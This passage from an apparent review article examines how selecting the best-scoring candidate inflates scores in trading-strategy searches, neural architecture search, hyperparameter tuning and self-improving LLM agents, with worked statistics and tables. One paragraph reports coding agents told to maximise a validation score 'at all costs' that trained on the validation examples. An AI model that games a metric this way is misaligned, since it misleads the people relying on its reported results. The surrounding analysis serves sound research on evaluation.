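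The held-out results are better evidence for the top 20 portfolios as a group, since 16 of them made money, compared with only 42 per cent of all the portfolios. But they come from one run with related portfolios, and the returns don't subtract trading costs, which can be large for shares in small Chinese companies.

In *EVOQUANTLAB*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison, testing their own system and four others on Chinese stocks, US stocks and cryptocurrencies. For each system in each market, they took the signal that scored best on the selection data and, without changing it, scored it again on later data. Of the fifteen selected signals, four, all in cryptocurrencies, had already lost money on the selection data.

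The other eleven all did worse on the held-out data. Their average Sharpe ratio fell from 3.64 to 1.04, and three turned negative. The average for the winners from Yang and colleagues' own system, EvoQuantLab, fell from 5.14 to 2.52, but it was the only system whose winners had positive ratios in all three markets on both sets of data.

The fall in the average is decent evidence of inflated scores, but the ranking of the systems is much less certain. The held-out periods lasted only about 10 to 15 weeks, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2. Of the fifteen held-out scores, only one was more than two standard errors from zero, and it was a loss. All the systems traded through the same three periods, so a market that happened to suit one kind of signal could have affected several results. The researchers also gave their own system 22 hours, while three of its four competitors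 finished in under half an hour.

The audit also shows that a winning strategy can rank low on held-out data and still be profitable, or rank high and be unprofitable. EvoQuantLab's winner in Chinese stocks finished below the median of its 36 retained candidates, which counts as a failure under PBO, but its held-out Sharpe ratio was 1.04. A competing system's winner in US stocks finished in the upper half of 15 candidates with a held-out Sharpe ratio of −0.08, although it had scored 6.53 on the selection data.

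### Failures that no trial count would reveal

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes about two dozen research campaigns with one system and reports both failures and successes. In the system's current form, a language model proposes trading ideas in a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code decides whether to accept them. The data come in three stages, called discovery, validation and holdout, and each campaign can open the holdout only once. To pass a stage, an idea must meet every requirement, such as making a profit after costs and remaining profitable if costs are higher.

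One trading rule from the model's thirteenth run came close to acceptance. It sold a kind of insurance against same-day falls in a technology-heavy fund of large US stocks, but only on Mondays and Tuesdays when the premium was high enough. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation. The system rejected the rule because its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.26 in the holdout and it lost money in one half of that period.

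The rule looked better in the second stage than in the first, so passing validation was not enough here. But validation covered only 43 trades over six months, and the holdout was also about six months long. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six months is at least 1.4, and probably more for a strategy that collects small premiums and occasionally suffers large losses. The holdout shows that 3.34 predicted the next six months poorly, but it can't show that the rule has no edge.

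Several other campaigns failed for reasons unrelated to the number of trials. One tested 232 simple rules on exchange-traded funds, and four passed discovery. Some bought after prices had fallen for 20 days and others after prices had risen for 20 days. If a condition and its opposite both work, the condition is probably irrelevant. These rules had profited from a rising market. In another campaign, an overnight options strategy reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.27 in validation, but 56 per cent of its payoff came from the rise of the index. A third campaign tested 138 ideas about short-term bets on bitcoin. Only one passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict.

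Any of these strategies could have passed the deflated Sharpe ratio and PBO tests, because a rising market or a leak can help a strategy in every part of the record. Zhang responded to the options result by adding a check that removes the market's movement before scoring such strategies. The check is easy to run and would also make a result like the random portfolio's 23 per cent less likely to be mistaken for skill.

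Two findings survived. The first is that stocks with a high share of trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse afterwards, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8 depending on the time horizon. A Bonferroni correction for two dozen campaigns would set the hurdle at about 3.1, which this result clears comfortably at some horizons and barely at others. The second is that the day's biggest losers tend to rebound after a market-wide crash. This is less convincing because it came from a campaign that set out to test whether such moves continue.

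Zhang reports on his own system, and many of the campaigns tested a fixed list of rules instead of ideas from a language model. The high failure rate is therefore better evidence of how hard profitable strategies are to find than of how well language models search.

### A code search that barely moved

Some searches find too little to overfit. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares its own trading agent with several others on a portfolio of ten US stocks. One competitor, HyperAgent, which improves itself by rewriting its own code, had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.72. Holding the ten stocks in equal weights scored almost the same, 0.70, because HyperAgent's code stayed close to the equal-weight template it started with. A simple momentum rule scored 1.44. The comparison covers only held-out scores, so it measures how well the code search performed but not how much its selection score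 was inflated.

The researchers' own agent, which learns how to use its memory of past trades, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.13. When they also let it write new planning code, the ratio fell to 0.41. They attribute the drop to having too little data to judge so many options.

These differences are large but uncertain. The researchers ran each system five times, with different random seeds, on the same 28 held-out episodes. Their agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.47 across seeds, but this doesn't account for luck in which period was tested. If each episode was one trading day, that luck alone would give a standard error of about 3.

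The held-out data may also have influenced the design. Xu, Han and colleagues say they keep several optional features switched off because those features lowered performance in a comparison. That comparison tested nine versions of the agent on the held-out episodes, and the default version ranked first with the same 2.13. If the researchers chose the default on that basis, they used those episodes to select the design, and the 2.13 is itself partly inflated by the winner's curse.

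## Does choosing among neural architectures overfit the validation data?

Searching for trading strategies means finding weak patterns in short records. Choosing among neural architectures is usually easier, because each candidate can be scored on thousands of labelled examples and some designs are much better than others. The winner's curse still inflates the best score, but it leads to a bad choice less often.

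*Neural architecture search* automates the design of a network's layers and connections. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) divide the process into three parts: a set of allowed designs, a method for choosing which ones to try, and a method for scoring them. They treat architecture search as a special case of *hyperparameter optimisation*, which tunes settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how fast the network learns.

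*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) provides a small example. Each network consists of copies of one block with six connections. Each connection performs one of five operations, such as averaging neighbouring pixels or passing the data on unchanged, so there are $5^6$, or 15,625, possible designs.

A search trains each design on one set of images and scores it on another, the *validation set*, which is its selection data. A separate *test set* is the held-out data. Random search, unlike guided search, ignores earlier scores when it picks the next design.

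### Tables of fully trained designs

Researchers usually can't tell how far the design with the best validation score falls short of the best design overall, because they haven't trained all the others. A *tabular benchmark* lists the results of every design in the set, so researchers can make this comparison. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the first was NAS-Bench-101, which gives validation and test accuracies for 423,624 designs, each trained three times. Dong and Yang's table covers three image datasets, with validation sets of 25,000, 5,000 and 3,000 images.

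On the smallest of these, ImageNet-16-120, the design with the lowest validation error did not have the lowest test error. *BANANAS* (2019) reports that this design had an error of 53.23 per cent on the validation images and 53.88 per cent on the test images. Another 23 designs had lower test errors, and the lowest was 53.16 per cent.

The winner's inflation was therefore 0.65 percentage points, and its test score was 0.73 points below the best. That shortfall probably overstates the real loss, because luck also raises the best of 15,625 test scores. With 3,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, although comparisons between architectures on the same images are less noisy.

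This choice would count as a success under PBO, since 24th place out of 15,625 is far above the median. The table also avoids the problem guided searches create for PBO, because Dong and Yang listed every design before scoring any. A full CSCV calculation would need each network's result on each image, which a researcher could get by running the trained networks Dong and Yang released.

Validation and test rankings agree well across the whole table of designs. *NN-Former* (2025) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.889 between them, so about 94 per cent of pairs of designs come in the same order on both. The order is less certain among the best designs. For the top 20 per cent, *NATS-Bench* (2020) compared rankings from one training run with rankings from the average of several runs. The correlations were between 0.70 and 0.77, so 12 to 15 per cent of pairs changed order. The ranking of the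 best designs therefore depends on random variation in training as well as on the choice of validation images.

A stronger search can also overfit more. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared two evolutionary algorithms with a simple local search, which makes small changes to a design and keeps those that help. The evolutionary algorithms found designs with better validation scores, but on test images they lost their lead to local search between 100 and 18,000 evaluations. By 100,000 evaluations, the differences between the three were not significant. Random search still did worst on the test images, so the other three methods were worthwhile even though the extra validation gains did not carry over.

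### Earlier evidence on selection bias

Researchers knew about this problem before neural architecture search became popular. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier on each of 1,000 artificial data sets of only 64 examples. They chose its settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores on the rest. The average cross-validation error kept falling as tuning continued, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps.

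They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmarks, most of them based on real data. The simple version had a single setting for how sensitive it was to differences between examples, while the flexible version had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, so with ideal tuning it could never have done worse. Yet the simple version had significantly lower test error on most benchmarks, and the flexible one was significantly better on only one. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better selection score, but its test error was 22.8 per cent, against 16.7 per cent for the simple one.

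Selection also distorted reported results. Some researchers tuned their settings on all the data and then ran cross-validation with those settings, so the held-out examples had already influenced the choice. Cawley and Talbot compared this with retuning inside each round of cross-validation. Tuning on all the data first gave lower error estimates on all 13 benchmarks, by a median of 0.2 percentage points and a maximum of 1.2, although the classifier had only two settings to tune. The difference was often as large as the gap between competing methods.

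In 2019, Li and Talwalkar asked how much better sophisticated architecture searches did than random search. Earlier papers had compared their methods with as few as one random design. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a more realistic budget by stopping the training of poor designs early, which let them try more than 700 designs for image classification. They also tested a version in which all designs share one set of trained weights, which avoids training each design separately.

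| Search | Image error (CIFAR-10) | Language-model perplexity (Penn Treebank) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random, with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, a leading search method, published result | 2.76% | 55.7 |

Lower is better in both columns. Random search came close to DARTS on images and, with shared weights, slightly beat it on language. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated the language search with different random seeds, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5. The 2.85 per cent image error in the table was the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92 per cent. The image results may also be too optimistic, because the researchers scored their candidate designs on the test set. The experiment is good evidence that random search is a strong baseline, but it can't reliably rank methods that differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

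### When further search makes the choice worse

Inflation alone does not mean that a search chose badly. If every validation score is five points too high, the best design still wins. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure whether the search replaced a better choice with a worse one. Let $c_t$ be the candidate with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials. Then

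$$\text{overtuning after } t \text{ trials} = \text{test error}(c_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test error}(c_{t'})$$

The second term is the lowest test error of any candidate that has led the search so far. *Relative overtuning* divides the difference between the two terms by the largest improvement in test error that any leader made over the first candidate. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of its largest improvement. A value above 1, which the researchers call severe, means that the final choice has a higher test error than the first candidate.

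Overtuning depends on the order of the trials, but PBO depends on how the winner ranks among all the candidates. Suppose a search tries seven designs in this order:

| Design | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | New leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (default) | 70% | 71% | Yes |
| B | 74% | 75% | Yes |
| C | 61% | 60% | No |
| D | 58% | 59% | No |
| E | 76% | 70% | Yes |
| F | 63% | 62% | No |
| G | 60% | 61% | No |

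The search ends with E, whose test accuracy is five points below B's. The best available improvement over the default was four points, so relative overtuning is 5/4, or 1.25, which is severe. But E ranks third of seven on the test data, above the median, so this split counts as a success under PBO. If every split looked like this one, PBO would be zero even though the developer would have done better to keep the default.

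If the search had tried E first, no other design would have taken the lead. The developer would still end up with E, but overtuning would be zero. Like PBO, overtuning doesn't measure how good the final choice is in absolute terms, so a search with some overtuning can still produce a better model than one that stops after a single trial.

Schneider and colleagues calculated overtuning for runs from seven earlier studies, mostly on tables of data and relatively small models. They left out the 38.5 per cent of runs in which test performance improved by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by such a small improvement would give unstable results. Among the remaining runs:

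- about 60 per cent had no overtuning
- about 70 per cent had relative overtuning below 0.1
- about 10 per cent had severe overtuning.

These shares exclude some runs, including those in which the first candidate was the best choice and any later leader made things worse, so the true rate of harmful searches could be higher than 10 per cent. But the test scores are noisy, and comparing the final choice with the luckiest earlier leader creates some apparent overtuning. The rate varied widely between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while two had overtuning in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15 per cent.

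The researchers analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each to find out what makes overtuning worse. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect levelled off. Increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of overtuning, and replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation cut them by nearly 40 per cent. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

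Inflation was also much larger with less data. For the linear model, scored by accuracy on a single validation split, the fitted results imply inflation of about 3.0 percentage points with 500 examples (100 of them for validation) and 0.5 with 5,000 (1,000 for validation).

Guided search overtuned less here than it can in theory. Two Bayesian optimisers, which use earlier scores to predict which settings to try next, were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but when they did, their relative overtuning was about a quarter smaller. However, these searches adjusted a limited number of settings and had less freedom to fit individual examples than a search that writes code.

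### Language models as network designers

Language models now run searches with that greater freedom. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model can examine the data, propose several networks with a training recipe for each, and modify earlier designs. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), a coding agent ran about 100 experiments in a row, making one change at a time and keeping it only if the validation score improved. The hill-climb that had a PBO of zero on pure noise followed the same rule, so such an agent could in principle also accumulate lucky gains.

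The best evidence that choosing among architectures often does not overfit the validation data comes from Bertran, Roth and Wu's *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models on eight data sets, including images, census records and text. Some runs lasted several hundred iterations. The agents saw each model's validation score but not the validation examples, which numbered at least 5,000. On all eight data sets, scores on separate held-out data closely followed the validation scores.

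The researchers think the agents avoided overfitting because a good training strategy is usually simple to describe. They tested this by summarising each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples. A new agent received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5 per cent of the original model's validation performance or beat it.

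They also replaced the numerical score with a single bit, which told the agent only whether a model was the best so far. The agents did just as well on held-out data, which suggests that they had been relying on large differences between strategies and not on small changes in the score. This restriction also limits how much luck can accumulate. If the final model can depend on the validation data only through one of $M$ possible messages, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its validation error differs from its true error by no more than

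$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples. With 50 trials, there are about 14 million ways to place seven improvements. For 5,000 examples, the researchers' guarantee at the seventh improvement is 4.7 percentage points. On the five classification tasks, the actual differences between validation and held-out scores were between zero and 1.9 points.

The agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". Some of these tests also used smaller validation sets or added incorrect labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result. The agents often produced this gap by training on the validation examples, which is leakage rather than the selection of a lucky score. New agents working from a short description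 could not reproduce these false gains.

The main results may not extend to less familiar problems. A few words can describe a good image classifier partly because the language model has learned how people build them. An unusual problem might need a longer description, which would leave more room for details that help only on the validation set.

Other studies differ in how well they check the winner. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), agents improved the training code of a small language model, and the researchers reran the final version with two new random seeds. They called the result a held-out score, but it came from the same validation data. New seeds can expose a lucky training run but not a design that happens to suit those data. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a study of mobile-phone networks, used a stronger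 check, scoring the winner once on separate simulated data.

*AutoBCI* (2026) compares six language models as designers of networks that interpret brain signals. The winning design, from Claude Opus, scored 66.3 per cent on the validation data, a gain of 3.0 points, while the best from Google's Gemini scored 63.6. Because the search selected designs by these same scores, some of the gain may be luck. The median score of Opus's designs also rose, from 61.6 to 65.5 per cent. This is better evidence of progress than the maximum, but typical designs from a guided search can also overfit the validation data.

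### When the advantage disappears

The effect of data size follows from the ratio $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, which is the share of a winner's lead that is real. The table below shows this share for designs with an average accuracy of 70 per cent. It assumes their errors are independent, so it somewhat understates the share for designs that make many of the same mistakes.

| Validation examples | Standard error of a score | Real share if true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points | Real share if it is 0.5 points |
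|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 54% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 92% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 98% | 37% |
| 25,000 | 0.3 points | nearly 100% | 75% |

Early in a search, when the designs are very different, 5,000 validation examples are enough to identify the better ones reliably. Once only similar designs remain, most of the winner's lead on the same examples is luck. Averaging scores can reduce this noise. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), for example, scores each design on several tasks and at several model sizes.

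Choosing the wrong design from several near-equals does little harm if they all work well. Near-equal trading strategies, by contrast, may all be worthless, so an investor can lose money by choosing any of them. With 5,000 validation examples, 100 neural designs and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points in true accuracy, the design with the highest validation accuracy would on average be about half a point less accurate than the truly best design. That difference still matters if a researcher uses it to claim that one search method is better than another.

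The number of validation examples can also overstate how much data a search has to learn from. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's average score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. It developed 34 methods using results from six models, and the researchers tested each method on a seventh. The validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had hundreds of task results, but it needed a method that would work for new models, and it had only six models to learn from. On the seventh model, the final method was about as accurate as the first method, so the search did little harm, but almost all of its apparent improvement was overfitting.

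## How much do self-improving language-model systems overstate their gains?

A self-improving language-model system runs a guided search over versions of itself, changing its instructions, memory or code but usually not the underlying model. The coding agents that designed models without overfitting had at least 5,000 validation examples, but self-improving systems often select on 200 tasks or fewer, so luck has more influence. Published papers don't always include the checks that would reveal this influence. Hu and Tang cite L. Arce's 2026 audit of 41 papers, *Most self-improving LLM-agent papers fail two or more evaluation traps*, which found that researchers commonly left out controls needed for a valid result.

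### The noise in a benchmark score

If a system has a true success rate of $p$ and attempts each of $n$ tasks once, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This covers chance in both the choice of benchmark tasks and the attempts, since a language model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. At 50 per cent accuracy on 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If 80 equally good candidates had independent scores, the highest would be, on average, about 2.43 standard errors, or 8.6 points, above their true success rate.

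| Tasks | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Average bias of the best of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 points | 30 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 17 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| 600 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

The real bias is usually smaller because candidates attempt the same tasks and so make correlated errors. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 8.6 points to 6.1.

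### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The main experiment ran for 80 steps and produced 80 new agents, of which about 41 (51.3 per cent) could still edit code.

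The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, while the original agent solved 20 per cent. Even a bias of 8.6 points would explain less than a third of that gain. The likely bias is smaller, because only about 41 agents worked and the system did not score them all on 200 tasks. An agent reached the full 200 only if it solved more than 40 per cent of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. If all 41 agents were equally good, luck would raise the best score on 60 tasks by about 14 points, but that would add only about 4 points to a score over 200. Luck on the other 140 tasks would add less, because those tasks helped to choose among only a few finalists.

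This calculation leaves out what the agents learned from their own logs, which could have led to features that suit those tasks. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Scoring the original and final agents on the remaining 300 would have measured the inflation directly.

Zhang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 exercises used for selection, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark of 225, the figures given in their abstract. Because the full benchmark includes the 50 selection exercises, comparing these results understates the inflation. If the agents did equally well on those 50 in both tests, their score on the other 175 rose from about 14.3 to 28.6 per cent. Performance on exercises not used for selection then doubled,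 but the gain was about 14 points instead of 24, so the selection score was substantially inflated.

Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, apparently on the same 50 exercises. This is good evidence that the search reliably finds a high-scoring agent, but it doesn't show how much of the score depends on those exercises, because any luck in the choice of exercises would affect all three runs.

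Tests on other benchmarks and models gave mixed results. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2, which is strong evidence of a general improvement. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original's 20.0. It had been selected while running on OpenAI's o3-mini, and when it ran on two Claude models instead, its advantage over the original agent on the full Polyglot benchmark was only 1.2 and 1.3 points, or about three exercises. A difference that small could easily be luck, though Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models. The Polyglot agent's gain was probably real for o3-mini but mostly specific to that model.

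### A model of keeping the better version

Hu and Tang studied simpler systems, which can be measured much more exactly. A small language model rewrites its own instruction, starting from a sentence such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model is given four of its mistakes and writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set of $n$ items and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K). They held out 600 items for each task.

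Their model splits the measured gain of rewrite $k$ into three parts:

$$\text{measured gain}_k = \text{true gain}_k + c + \eta_k$$

All the rewrites in a generation share the error $c$, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. If that instruction scored low by chance, every rewrite's gain looks larger than it is. The error $\eta_k$ is specific to each rewrite. Only $\eta_k$ can make the loop select the wrong rewrite, but both errors affect how large the selected rewrite's gain appears.

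If true gains have a standard deviation of $s$ and the individual errors have a standard deviation of $e_\eta$, the best of $K$ rewrites overstates its gain by an average of

$$\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve, or 1.03 for four rewrites. The shared error drops out because it averages zero on fresh items. Suppose that $s$ is 5 points and the individual errors have a variance of 0.05 per item, which is within the range that Hu and Tang measured. With 16 items, $e_\eta$ is 5.6 points and the average overstatement is 4.3 points. With 256 items, these fall to 1.4 and 0.4.

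The formula applies to the top-scoring rewrite whether or not the loop accepts it. Accepting only rewrites with a positive measured gain makes the bias worse when most rewrites are harmful. For example, a rewrite whose true effect is one standard error below zero passes about 16 per cent of the time. When it does, its measured gain exceeds its true effect by an average of 1.53 standard errors, so a harmful change looks like a modest improvement.

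Most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, as 75 to 100 per cent did on TREC. Only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites beat the instruction they would replace, and their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Rewrites proposed by larger models did little better.

To test the model, Hu and Tang repeatedly split the 600 items, picked the best rewrite of each generation on one part, and measured its lead on the other. When they used 16 items for selection, the winner kept only 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead over the average rewrite. The model predicted this share with an average error of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it used the actual distribution of true effects. The error was 0.064 when the model assumed a bell curve, because a few very bad rewrites skewed the actual distribution.

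### Inflation in complete runs

The main study used two small Qwen models, with eight runs of 20 generations for each of four combinations of model and task. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and tests beforehand. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

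| Selection items | Overstated gain, changes accepted in generation 1 | Model's prediction | Inflation after 11 to 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

(The last column subtracts the inflation of the original instruction, which can be positive or negative by chance.)

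The close agreement in generation 1 is partly due to averaging. With 16 items, the smaller model's gains were overstated by 1.9 points on TREC, where the prediction was 5.9, and by 12.9 points on Banking77, where the prediction was 7.0. Each of these averages is based on only four to six accepted changes.

Inflation grew over the generations, but much more slowly than in the hill-climb on random returns, where every accepted step added luck. With 16 items, most of the final inflation was present after the first accepted change. Hu and Tang suggest that growth slows because a new instruction has to beat the current one's inflated score, so a small lucky gain is no longer enough. This "lock-in" could also block real improvements, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

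Twenty generations of four rewrites make 80 candidates. If these were independent and equally good, the best one's score on 16 items would overstate its true performance by about 30 points. The observed bias was smaller, at 13 to 20 points, which suggests that the similarity between rewrites and the poor quality of most of them reduced the bias by more than the search's guidance increased it. This may not be true of systems that can add separate code for each kind of task.

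The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions as well as more accurate scores. This held on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. Set size had no clear effect on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. An earlier, smaller experiment had suggested that loops with 16 items would worsen performance on Banking77. In the main study, they ended 0.6 points below the original instruction, well within the noise, although their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not beat the simple rule of keeping any change that scored better over whole runs.

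On TREC, the loops with 16 items both overstated their gains and missed about 10 points of real improvement that the smaller model achieved with 256 items. On Banking77, the reported gains were not real, but the loops did little harm.

When a loop starts from a better instruction, it has less room to improve and its reported progress is more misleading. The researchers restarted the loop from a competent instruction with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the first four runs with 16 selection items, the average reported gain on TREC was 12.5 points, but accuracy on the held-out items fell by 2.2 points. On Banking77, the loops reported an average gain of 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy did not improve. With 256 selection items, the reported gains were closer to the real ones, at 5.4 points against 4.3 on TREC and 3.3 against 1.8 on Banking77. Four more runs on each task supported the pattern,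 but the researchers decided to add them after seeing the earlier results, so they treat the combined tests as exploratory.

### The same problem in two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two programs for improving prompts. GEPA evolves instructions by having a language model reflect on failures, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of candidate instructions at the start and searches among them. The table compares GEPA's gains in validation score with its gains on the 600 held-out items.

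| Starting instruction and validation items | TREC, validation gain | TREC, held-out gain | Banking77, validation gain | Banking77, held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, 16 items | 38.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA's own best, 16 items | 25.0 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA's own best, 256 items | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The held-out gains were nevertheless about as large with 16 validation items as with 256. Starting from a one-sentence prompt with a budget of 2,250 scorings, GEPA gained 18.5 points on TREC with 16 items and 19.0 with 256. Each program took fewer scorings to evaluate on the small set, so the budget allowed a pool of 91 programs instead of 9, and the extra search apparently made up for the noisier selection. A small validation set can therefore be reasonable for searching even though its score is useless as a measure of progress. GEPA's developers report accuracy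 on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on their published gains.

MIPROv2 overstated its gains less. With 16 items, the overstatement was 5.5 points on TREC and 6.6 on Banking77. But having so few items hurt its choice of instruction more. On TREC, it gained 5.8 held-out points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77, the instruction it chose with 16 items was 1.6 points worse than the original. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed set of proposals, so it can't compensate for noise by generating more.

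Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the selection model predicted, while MIPROv2's on TREC was only about 0.6 times the prediction. Hu and Tang note that GEPA uses its validation scores to build the pool of candidates as well as to choose from it. This fits the general concern about guided search, but the programs differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the scores twice.

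All of these experiments improved written instructions, using language models with at most 27 billion parameters and tasks with clear answers. Coding agents vary more from run to run, which would make the winner's curse larger in Hu and Tang's model. The experiments' figures of 13 to 20 points shouldn't be applied directly to a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had more tasks and larger real gains.

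### A large gap with almost no loss

Gains can be greatly overstated even when the choice itself is sound. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) gives an example. Its agent, RSEA, writes itself a guide containing a strategy, a list of skills and some procedures, and revises the guide after each round of tasks. RSEA normally learns from one set of tasks and uses another to choose the best guide. In one experiment, the researchers used the same tasks for both.

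Without separate selection tasks, RSEA scored 100 per cent on the tasks it had learned from and 66.7 per cent on the test tasks, which were text-based household chores. Nguyen and colleagues call this severe overfitting. The normal version scored 67.3 per cent on the same test, and the agent without any guide scored 63.6 per cent. Removing the separate selection tasks therefore lowered the test score by 0.6 points, and almost all of the 33-point gap was inflation in the score on the tasks RSEA had learned from.

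That difference is too small to measure reliably. A related experiment in the same paper gave each version 162 attempts, where a difference of 0.6 points would be one success. The results are compatible with a loss of several points, no loss, or a slight benefit.

The perfect score probably came more from memorization than from lucky selection. RSEA's development pool had only 30 tasks, and its instructions for revising the guide include recording where the model found objects. Listing an object's location helps when the same task comes up again, but not in a different household. It did no harm on new tasks, which would explain why test performance hardly changed.

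Separate selection tasks were more useful on WebShop, a simulated online store. Every guide that RSEA wrote there lowered its score on the selection tasks, so it used none of them and performed about as well as the basic agent. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no such check, scored 0.136, compared with 0.429 for the basic agent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the check matters more than what the agent writes. Their own comparison only partly supports this, because some methods seldom produce harmful changes for a check to catch. Agent Workflow Memory, which also has no check, had the best scores on both WebShop and a customer-service benchmark.

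### What a rising score can hide

A system's average score can rise even when it no longer solves some tasks it used to solve. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four improvement methods to two kinds of agent on 97 banking-support tasks and 89 coding tasks, producing 16 evolved agents. They then ran each original and evolved agent eight times on every task and measured *reliability* (the average success rate) and *coverage* (the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once).

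Reliability improved in 11 of the 16 cases and coverage in 10. But all 16 evolved agents solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved and failed every time on others that the original had solved. One agent raised reliability on the banking tasks by 5.2 points while gaining 13 tasks and losing 10.

Some of this turnover would happen even if the agent didn't change. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task, it will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57 per cent of the time. If the same agent made two sets of eight attempts, it would solve such a task in one set but not the other nearly half the time. With 20 such tasks, an unchanged agent would appear to gain about five and lose about five. The losses are still worth reporting, but a task that the agent no longer solves is weak evidence that it has lost an ability.

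The methods used some tasks for training and others for validation, and never saw the test tasks. The published results allow a rough comparison of the average change in reliability on each group:

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking support | +2.6 points | +4.0 points | +1.1 points |
| Coding | +2.9 points | −3.0 points | +2.1 points |

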